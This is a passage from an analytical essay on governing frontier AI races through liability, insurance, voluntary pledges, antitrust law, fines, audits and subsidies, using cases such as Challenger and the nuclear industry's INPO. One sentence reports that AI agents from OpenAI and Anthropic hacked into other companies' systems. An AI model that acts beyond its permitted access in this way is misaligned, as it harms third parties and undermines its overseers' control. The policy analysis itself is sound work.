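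Ordinary accident law already covers at least some harms that AI developers cause. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls it America's current default way of governing frontier AI. The EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that voluntary safety standards already have some legal force, because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not only by what is common. In 1932, a court found a tugboat owner at fault for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues want developers to document their safety decisions in enough detail for a court or auditor to check. These records would make lawsuits easier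 to win, but they would not help the victims of a company that cannot pay.

A 2024 proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil deals with this more directly. If an AI system caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk the developer ran, since nobody could collect them after the catastrophe itself. The idea is ingenious, but the court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, and part of the appeal of liability was that it spared the state such estimates. A catastrophe might also come without a smaller accident first.

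The most detailed case for compulsory insurance is *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* by Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much themselves, so the case for insuring them rests less on inability to pay than on competition, overconfidence and neglect of safety research. In 2025 Trout thought smaller developers were much more exposed, but some have since grown enormously. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. The largest start-ups may now be able to pay $20 billion, though a severe pandemic would cost far more than any of these companies owns.

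Trout proposes a narrow insurance mandate for a few leading developers, covering only catastrophes whose victims are not customers. He thinks a broad mandate would do little good. A specialised insurer would provide the cover, preferably a mutual that the developers own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it owned alone. The specialised insurer would have the incentive and expertise to inspect its members and fund shared safety research. Existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, so the mandate would create cover that hardly exists today.

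Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity, are more pessimistic about liability and insurance as tools for AI safety, based on lessons from cybersecurity. Sceptics of insurers as regulators point to cases where insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking and the hiding of information. A single mutual insurer would not need to compete on price, but it would be owned by the firms it was supposed to discipline. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the more basic problem that insurers and developers may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident", whereas a release of radiation is comparatively easy to recognise.

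Trout accepts that no commercial insurer can cover human extinction. He expects that precautions against insurable catastrophes would also reduce the chance of extinction, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. That is plausible for precautions against theft of a model, but more doubtful when the risk comes from an AI system that becomes dangerous only once it is far more capable than the systems the insurer has data on.

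### Production pressure and the loss of Challenger

The firm in the example rejects maintenance after comparing two sums of money, but organisations can also neglect safety without making such a comparison. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings failed to close the gap on an unusually cold morning. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it after conferring in private.

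In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA came to accept the danger gradually, through decisions that each followed its procedures and seemed reasonable to the people who made them. She rejected the view that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. She traced the problem back to 1981, when engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, although the design allowed for no erosion. The engineers investigated, concluded that the seal still had a safety margin and accepted the risk, and the next flights returned safely. When erosion recurred, sometimes worse than before, they compared it with what earlier flights had survived and widened the range that they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance".

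In her account, production pressure mattered mostly because it put the burden of proof on engineers who wanted to stop. NASA had promised Congress frequent flights, and a redesign would have grounded the shuttle. These engineers needed hard data, while the case for continuing could rest on the last successful flight. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers had a serious worry but few measurements from cold weather, so they lost the argument.

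Some engineers who had opposed the launch disagreed with Vaughan and thought managers had simply overruled a clear warning. Both accounts may be partly right, since years of accepted erosion would have made the warning easier to overrule.

If Vaughan is right, larger fines or damages would have done little, because they deter people who know they are taking an unacceptable risk. A fixed limit enforced by outsiders might do more, since it would not loosen each time a flight returned safely. NASA set an internal limit in 1985, a formal launch constraint on the booster joints, but a manager in the booster programme waived it before each later flight, including Challenger's last.

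As with Columbia, this happened in a public agency with no profit motive. NASA depended on annual budgets and on its reputation for meeting targets, so it too had a short time horizon. Handing a dangerous technology to the state would therefore not remove the pressure to keep to a schedule.

### Do share prices make firms look further ahead?

Some economists argue that private owners have longer time horizons than politicians, because owners can sell their assets. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over its whole future. If they expect an expensive accident in ten years, the price falls now, and an owner who plans to sell next year loses money. Similarly, a landowner may plant trees that will mature after her death, because she can sell a half-grown forest. A politician cannot sell a stake in benefits that arrive after he leaves office. Some AI companies were worth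 tens of billions of dollars in 2025 while still making losses, which is evidence that investors can be patient.

This is a good answer for the firm that would pay in full after ten years. Suppose the 15% discount rate reflects its managers' impatience, while investors discount at 8%. The maintenance is worth about $23 million to the investors, more than it costs, so someone could profit by buying the firm and maintaining the plant properly.

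Even well-informed, patient investors would mark down the shares of the firm that owns $1 billion if it paid for the maintenance. At a discount rate of 8%, spending $20 million every year reduces the firm's value by $250 million, while saving $5 million every year adds only about $63 million. The share price reflects distant losses only if shareholders bear them, and limited liability means that shareholders would not bear most of this one.

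Investors also need to be able to see the risk. A company's accounts show its maintenance budget but not a fall from 1% to 0.5% in the chance of a rare accident. When John Graham and two colleagues surveyed about 400 American financial executives for a 2005 paper, roughly 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Such cuts would make little sense if investors could easily tell real savings from neglected maintenance.

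Very distant harm has almost no effect on a share price, even when investors understand it. At a discount rate of 8% a year, a $10 billion loss a century from now is worth about $4.5 million today. A catastrophe that destroyed a company and killed its customers would reduce the value of its shares no more than an ordinary bankruptcy would. Politicians may neglect such risks too, since elections come every few years, but a safety law stays in force after the people who passed it leave office, unless their successors repeal it or stop enforcing it.

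## Voluntary commitments and industry self-policing

Firms can do a lot to improve safety without a law. They can promise to be careful, inspect each other, and expel firms that cheat from their industry association. Regulation is worth imposing only if it works better than these voluntary measures, whose success depends largely on whether a firm loses anything by breaking its promise.

In the earlier example, two firms compete for a prize and both race. If one promised to be careful and kept its word, its expected payoff would fall from 20 to 3.2, while the chance of disaster would fall only from 20% to 16.4%. Rivals can see that such a promise is unlikely to last, so they have little reason to copy it.

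If both firms keep such a promise, each expects a payoff of 47 and could gain only 0.6 more by secretly racing, so an expected penalty above 0.6 deters this. If the firms catch only one breach in four, the penalty itself must exceed 2.4. Such a small penalty works only while each firm trusts the other. It can preserve trust between careful firms but can't create it, because a firm that expects its rival to cheat gains 16.8 by cheating too.

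### A pledge that firms may decline

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study a pledge of this kind in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using a model of an AI race that some of them had published earlier. Two firms develop a technology in rounds, and in each round a firm either takes precautions or skips them. In the paper's main example, a firm that skips them works 1.5 times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the chance of disaster is below one in three, both firms do better by skipping precautions, because the extra speed more than makes up for the occasional loss. If it is above about 78%, firms tend to take precautions without any pressure. Between these values is the dilemma zone, where both firms would do better by taking precautions but tend to skip them.

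A regulator who punished every skipped precaution would also slow firms down where the risk is low and speed is beneficial. To punish only in the dilemma zone, the regulator would need to know how large the risk is, which may be unknown early in a technology's development. Han and colleagues propose letting each firm choose, before the race, whether to sign a pledge to take precautions. The pledge takes effect only if both firms sign. If a firm signs and then skips precautions, either its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A firm that declines to sign can openly skip precautions without being punished.

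A reckless firm can decline to sign, but signers in the model are careful only towards other signers and race against anyone who has declined, so a firm that stays out never gets to race against a careful signer. A signer does about as well as a decliner when the two meet, and in the dilemma zone it does better when it meets another signer. Han and colleagues calculate how behaviour spreads in a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing best. Open racing is most common when the risk is low. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most common players are those who sign, keep their word and punish cheats. At higher risks, most players are careful without signing.

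Whether firms cheat depends on the strength of the punishment. In one version of the model, a punisher gives up 0.3 of its own speed to take 1 from the cheat, which leaves the punisher at 0.7 and the cheat at 0.5, so cheating brings no advantage. In another version, the punisher loses as much speed as the cheat, and some firms that sign the pledge and cheat survive. Han and colleagues conclude that signers need an effective way to punish, and suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation as one possibility. They also think legal contracts could enforce the pledge.

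There are reasons to apply this result carefully. In the model, a disaster hurts only the firm that took the risk, so a 30% chance of one can count as acceptable. If the disaster also hurt bystanders, a firm's freedom to decline the pledge would be much harder to defend, because the firm would be imposing that risk on people who had no say. The basic model also assumes that signers always notice a breach. Contracts need courts to enforce them, so the result supports letting firms choose whether to join more than leaving enforcement to them. With six firms instead of two, signers would also have to decide whether one refusal released them all, although Han and colleagues expect the same broad results with more players.

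### The nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The best-known case of successful self-policing began with an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made much the same mistake after a similar valve stuck open. Their reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time, but nobody made sure that the crew at Three Mile Island learned from the incident.

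In 1979 the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share safety lessons and inspect each other's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees tells its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that one more serious accident, at any plant, could turn the public against all of them. Each utility therefore had a selfish interest in how the worst operator behaved.

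INPO sends a team to each plant every year or two, including experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The team watches people at work, reports its criticisms to the utility's senior managers and grades the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but in Rees's account its president showed them to the assembled chief executives once a year, with each utility's name attached. Executives whose plants had done badly were deeply embarrassed in front of their peers.

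Besides embarrassment, utilities had financial and regulatory reasons to heed INPO. Their mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered INPO's grades when setting premiums. The federal regulator, the NRC, could also close a plant, and events at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, suggest how much that mattered. INPO had criticised the plant's managers for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board, and the company's top executives left. Rees describes the NRC as a gorilla in the closet, meaning that INPO could usually persuade utilities by itself, partly because everyone knew the NRC might intervene if it failed.

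American plants did become more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979 and shutdowns cost owners a lot of money. Peer inspection has also failed badly at least once. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage.

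The utilities had another advantage that AI developers lack. In the 1980s most of them were regional monopolies with state-regulated prices, so a utility that shut down a reactor for repairs lost money but kept its customers. It could also share safety knowledge without helping a competitor.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster alarmed the chemical industry, and Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care the following year. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988 as a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. They assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association did not require outside checks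 or expel any member for falling short.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on more than 3,000 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. Companies had to report their toxic emissions to the government. King and Lenox weighted the emissions by each chemical's toxicity and compared each plant's total with the level expected for its size and line of business. They then looked at how performance changed over time among companies inside and outside the programme.

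Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. The industry was getting cleaner, but after the programme began, its members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that without penalties, the programme attracted companies that wanted the good name without intending to do the work.

Dirty companies might have improved slowly whether or not they joined. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study of nearly 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001, and found that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion paper, they found that membership cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. The difference makes sense given who bears the harm. An explosion can destroy the company's own plant, kill its workers and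 draw reporters and legislators to the whole industry, whereas steady emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

A pledge without penalties may still help with harms that firms already have some reason to avoid, such as embarrassing failures in AI products that customers use, but it seems a poor remedy for externalities.

### Promises by AI developers

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy of pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up with them. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors rushed ahead. Anthropic was in the position of the lone careful firm in the two-firm example, and on those terms the reasoning is hard to fault. But the company dropped its promise when competition grew fierce,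 which is when the public would have needed it. The organisers of a critical statement later cited the decision as evidence against the company, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a responsible company can start a "Race to the Top" by setting an example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and some of them care about safety. It should work best for practices that are cheap and visible. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to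 the bottom, and he proposes legislation in the same essay.

The nearest thing to a mutual pledge is an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The background was alarming: OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. As The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* describes it, the one-page document calls for four layers of control in each company:

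- technical controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor that assesses them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

On paper, the accord resembles INPO's system, with outside inspection and reports to people senior enough to act, but it lacks INPO's penalties. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcing it. The signers were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Each company hires its own auditor and can replace it, which may encourage leniency, as it did when New York garages inspected their customers' cars.

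Reactions to the accord varied with what people thought the alternative was. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself will reduce the risk.

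The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each also "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. These dates make the pledges easier to check, since by February anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord also does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

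Anthropic has since gone somewhat further on its own. In November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

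The delay hurts the company but may do little for everyone else. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues while the training run is on hold. The 14-day rule would have a larger effect if it stayed in force while AI increasingly automated AI research, postponing the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

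Amodei wants the law to impose a similar waiting period on all frontier AI developers, initially of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first of the same two milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the difference between 14 days and 60 or more probably reflects, at least in part, how much longer a company is willing to wait when its competitors have to wait too.

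### Antitrust law

An agreement among the leading developers to slow down could be illegal in the United States, even if it would be much better than a promise by one developer alone. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output much as they treat price-fixing. Customers who prove that such an agreement harmed them can recover three times their losses.

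Antitrust law has good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors to develop a technology more slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that would have reduced pollution, and the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. A court cannot easily tell whether companies are pausing for safety or for profit, particularly when the same pause might serve both.

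Good intentions are not a defence either. In a 1978 case, a society of professional engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price for contracts, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings and bridges. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. It held that such arguments should be made to Congress, which had chosen competition as the general rule and could make exceptions.

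The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement. This may be hard to prove, because companies are allowed to lobby together for a law, and courts do not infer an agreement merely because competitors behave alike. Each company also remains free to slow down alone, as Anthropic did. But even a weak lawsuit gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its executives out of the talks needed for a mutual pledge.

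Enforcing a pledge may also break competition law. In Han and colleagues' model, signers punish a cheat by slowing it down. Real companies that did this together, for example by refusing to sell a rival computing power, might be organising an illegal boycott. This legal risk puts pressure on competitors to drop the penalties that would make their pledge work. Milder cooperation, such as joint safety research or a common way of testing models, is legally safer because courts usually weigh its benefits against any harm to competition.

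Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Defense Production Act offers a precedent for something in between. It gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The government's role makes it harder for them to use the agreement as cover for a cartel.

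A public rule avoids the antitrust problem more simply than a waiver. Companies can obey the same statute without making an agreement with each other, and the state can punish violators without other companies organising a boycott. A waiver would let willing companies make and perhaps enforce an agreement sooner than Congress is likely to pass a law, but it could not bind a developer that chose not to join.

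## How binding rules change what competitors choose

A law can punish a careless firm without any agreement among its rivals. Whether the threat deters the firm depends on how the expected punishment compares with what the firm gains by moving faster.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose the law requires both firms in the earlier example to be careful, and a fast firm expects to pay a fine of *F* on average.

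| What a firm expects | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 47 | 3.2 |
| Firm is fast | 47.6 − *F* | 20 − *F* |

As with the penalty for breaking a pledge, any *F* above 0.6 keeps a firm careful while its rival is careful. If *F* is above 16.8, the firm does best to be careful whatever its rival does, and the race stops.

Between these two values, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With an expected fine of 5, a firm facing a fast rival still expects a higher payoff from speed (15) than from care (3.2). It will choose care only if it thinks its rival is at least 73% likely to do the same. An expected fine of 12 lowers that threshold to 30%. A fine in this range can also fail to change the firms' behavior, so that they keep racing and pay the fines. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a similar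 range at intermediate levels of hazard, where firms may either race or hold back together.

Some evidence suggests that people in a race respond more to their rivals' choices than to their own risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a game in which an unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 but raised the player's chance of a setback. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option. The most robust predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. This finding is tentative because it came from an exploratory analysis, after the preregistered hypotheses failed. If it holds for companies, a law may work partly by reassuring each firm that its rivals will also avoid unsafe choices.

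The expected fine is the actual fine multiplied by the detection probability, the chance that the authorities find and prove a breach. To make care a firm's best choice whatever its rival does, the fine must exceed 67.2 if the authorities catch one breach in four, and 168 if they catch one in ten. A fine of 168 is more than the whole prize and perhaps more than the firm can pay, and a judgment-proof firm would ignore the part it could not pay. If a firm could pay only out of the prize, the state could collect only when that firm won a safe prize, which happens 40% of the time when both firms are fast. Even a fine that took the entire prize would then work only if the detection probability were above 42%.

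### The dilemma zone

These figures are based on the assumption that society wants both firms to be careful. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when that is true, using the round-based race model that they later extended to voluntary pledges. A careful firm completes one step per round, while a firm that skips safety completes *s* steps but has a probability *p* of losing all its gains in a disaster. The first firm to complete *W* steps takes the prize, and firms that finish together split it. In the main case, the prize is so large and can be won so soon that firms can ignore the cost of safety and the income they earn along the way.

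Two careful firms each gain half the prize over *W* rounds. Their average gain per round is set to 1, and the other payoffs are measured relative to it. If only one firm skips safety, it wins the whole prize *s* times as fast and keeps it with probability 1 − *p*.

| Average gain per round | Rival is careful | Rival skips safety |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 1 | 0 |
| Firm skips safety | 2*s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*) |

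Both firms are better off careful when 1 is greater than *s*(1 − *p*), which means that *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*.

In a large population of firms that copy whoever is doing better, care spreads more readily than recklessness if it earns more against a rival who is equally likely to be careful or reckless. That requires 1 + 0 to be greater than 3*s*(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* at 1.5, these formulas give the dilemma zone described earlier, which covers disaster probabilities from 0.33 to 0.78. At 0.6, for example, two careful firms gain 1 each and two reckless firms gain 0.6 each, but a reckless firm facing a careful rival gains 1.2.

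Han and colleagues think regulation has no effect when the risk is above the zone, because firms are already careful to protect themselves, and that it can do harm when the risk is below it. At a disaster probability of 0.1, two reckless firms gain 1.35 each, and a rule that made them careful would lower each firm's payoff by 0.35. When the prize is so distant that income earned before reaching it matters more, part of their advice reverses. At low risks, firms are then more careful than is best for their combined payoff, and Han and colleagues would encourage them to take risks.

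The claim about high risks depends heavily on the copying process. At a disaster probability of 0.9, a firm facing a reckless rival still gains 0.15 from recklessness and nothing from care, so neither of two firms already racing has a reason to stop alone. In the model, they stop because players keep experimenting and copying each other over a very long period. A few companies in a single race may not have that long, and a binding rule could make them all stop at once.

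More competitors also widen the zone, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one reckless team, and that team wins. With five teams, the upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94, while the lower boundary stays at 0.33.

### Adding harm to outsiders

The claim that rules do harm at low risks depends on the assumption that disasters hurt only the racers. Han and colleagues relax this slightly in an extension where a disaster also destroys some or all of what a careful rival has earned. When the prize is near, the boundaries do not move, because a careful firm racing a reckless one would win almost nothing even without a disaster.

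Harm to people outside the race is different. Suppose each disaster costs outsiders *h* times as much as it costs the firm. A reckless firm then contributes *s*(1 − *p*) in gains per round and takes away *sph* in harm to others. Society is better off with two careful firms when *p* is above

(1 − 1/*s*) / (1 + *h*).

With *s* at 1.5, the lower boundary falls from 33% to 17% if outsiders lose as much as the firm does, to 3% if they lose ten times as much, and to 0.3% if they lose a hundred times as much. The upper boundary stays at 78%, because the firms do not bear outsiders' losses and so behave as before. The dilemma zone between the two boundaries then covers most of the range.

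Outsiders can also benefit from speed. If a success is worth four times as much to the public as to the firm, and a disaster also destroys that benefit, the boundary for a tenfold harm rises from 3% to 11%. So a regulator still has to weigh the benefits the public loses through delay. But the argument for leaving reckless firms alone is strong only for products whose failures mainly hurt their makers, and weak for a technology that could cause a pandemic.

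### Floors, prizes and speed limits

Instead of fining firms for moving fast, a regulator can set a minimum safety standard, make the prize smaller, limit how fast anyone works, limit the number of competitors or pay firms to be careful. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares several of these options in a single model. In the model, three AI labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on research into more capable models. The race begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

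Faster research improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Faster research also leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe, and a catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them.

| Rule | Computing power each lab puts into research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 75% |
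| Every lab must spend 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| Winning the prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common limit on research that delays the finish by 12 months at most | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common limit with no maximum delay | 0.06% | 6% |
| The same limit for one lab only | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for the others | 57% |
| Only two labs compete | 11% | 53% |

These figures are better for comparing rules than for forecasting. The 75% starting risk is an input Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, whereas surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. If the starting risk is 25%, the common limit lowers it to about 4%. The tiny research shares also depend heavily on the assumptions that labs lose only 3% a year by waiting and that income from customers does not count.

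The safety floor lowers the risk, but it also makes speed less dangerous, so the labs race faster, using all the computing power the rule allows, and part of the benefit is lost. Gan applies this result to the White House accord, whose audits can reduce the risk in the model but do not slow the race.

In Gan's model, the risk is also lower when fewer labs are racing, and it is 81% with four or five. But a law that kept other labs out would give the remaining ones more power over prices.

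Making the prize less unequal has a practical advantage, because inspectors can measure profits more easily than precautions. In the two-firm example, a law that gave the loser 38% of any safe prize would make care the best choice whatever the rival did, without any fine. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the share needed approaches one half as the catastrophe becomes worse. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies profit-sharing in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. There it should act like a reduction in enmity, since a team that shares in its rival's profits minds losing less. When two teams know each other's capabilities, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 nearly halves the danger. But the prize also rewards useful innovation, and a firm that must hand over 38% of it has less reason to enter the race.

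*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also considers a deposit that a developer would pay before deploying a system and forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To make the developer wait as long as society would want, the deposit must equal twice the loss that a catastrophe inflicts on each of the two players. The paper acknowledges that nobody could post that much for a global disaster. A smaller deposit would still delay deployment somewhat, and the money would be available even if the company later went bankrupt.

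### Paying firms to be careful

In the two-firm example, a reward for care has the same effect on a firm's choice as a fine of equal size for speed. A reward above 16.8 makes care the best choice against any rival. The state never collects a fine that deters both firms, but it would have to pay a successful reward to both, at a total cost of about a third of the prize. With a reward, however, the state does not have to worry about firms that cannot pay a fine, and it can leave each firm to prove that it took care.

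In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) use their race model to compare punishing reckless players with rewarding careful ones. Careful players can slow down a reckless rival or speed up a careful one, but doing either slows them down somewhat. Inside the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduces recklessness more than rewards do. Below the zone, strong punishment stops risk-taking that benefits the racers, while rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the level of risk is unknown, and sanctions for technologies such as new aircraft and medical products, where it may be clear early on that the risk is high. This advice again leaves out harm to outsiders. If that harm is large, little of the risk-taking that punishment would stop is desirable.

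In the same model, players who give rewards stay rare, because careful players who accept rewards without giving any do better. That is a reason for the state to fund the rewards. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits for safety research, advantages in government purchasing and public honours. Arbel points to the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases and led to hundreds of new medicines. The companies already had money, and the credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel thinks AI companies are in a similar position. He writes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured, but gave the team 1% to 2%.

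Tax officials would have to distinguish safety research from work that simply makes models more capable, and the two overlap a great deal. Arbel replies that companies already have all the incentive they need to improve capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. But a company could simply claim the credit for research it was going to do anyway. A modest credit would also fall far short of a sixth of the prize, roughly what it takes to stop the race in the two-firm example. Tax credits seem more likely to increase safety research than to change how fast competitors go.

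### Auditors and what they are paid for

Audits make a fine of any given size more effective. If they raise the chance of detection from 10% to 60%, the fine needed in the two-firm example falls from 168 to 28. But auditors respond to incentives too, as the New York garages did when they competed for the drivers whose cars they were supposed to test.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) adds auditors to the race model of Han and colleagues. An auditor can invest in good methods, which catch 60% of unsafe conduct, or do without them and catch nothing. Good methods lower the auditor's payoff by 1 unit per company. The government cannot tell the two kinds of auditor apart, but companies know which kind they face before deciding how to behave.

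In Bova's model, paying auditors a bounty for each breach they find fails completely, though it looks efficient because the government pays only auditors who find something. Take a company that behaves well only when its auditor is good. A good auditor deters it, finds no breach, earns no bounty and ends up 1 unit worse off for having invested, while a poor auditor spends and loses nothing. Auditors therefore learn not to invest, and the companies go back to cutting corners. A larger bounty does not help, because a deterred company leaves no breaches to find. Bova adds that bounties may tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent breaches.

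The alternative is to pay every auditor in advance and take the money back from any auditor who misses a breach. Good methods cost an auditor 1 unit, so with a payment of 1.2, a good auditor who deters the company keeps the payment and gains 0.2. A poor auditor loses the payment when the company cuts corners unnoticed, and gains nothing. Investing in good methods is now profitable, as it is with any payment above 1 unit.

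This scheme works only if the government discovers breaches that the auditor missed, so the government needs to monitor AI incidents itself. That seems feasible for ordinary failures, but a poor audit of a rare, catastrophic risk might go unnoticed until the catastrophe happens.

A government with that capacity could also inspect the companies directly. Bova finds that a public inspector with the same detection rate would eliminate reckless behaviour throughout the dilemma zone, while private auditors would leave some of it in place. Bova still prefers auditors combined with public oversight, because auditors stop investing where they cannot change what companies do, so they slow low-risk development less. This advantage matters less when outsiders bear much of the harm, because Bova's calculations show that over-regulation is then no longer an important concern.

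### Four conditions

A larger fine can make up for weak detection, up to the limit of what a firm can pay, but not for a rival beyond the law's reach or a rule that requires too little. A binding rule is likely to change what competitors choose only under four conditions.

- The rule covers every serious competitor. A heavy fine on only one of the two firms would leave it as exposed as a firm that keeps a safety promise alone, and would reduce the danger only a little. In Gan's model, restraining one lab of three achieves 27% of what the same limit achieves when it binds all of them. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, are more hopeful about partial coverage. They simulate races on networks where a few players have far more connections than the rest, and conclude that intervening with this minority could influence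 everyone. But the influence works through imitation, and a developer outside the rule could win the prize by declining to imitate.
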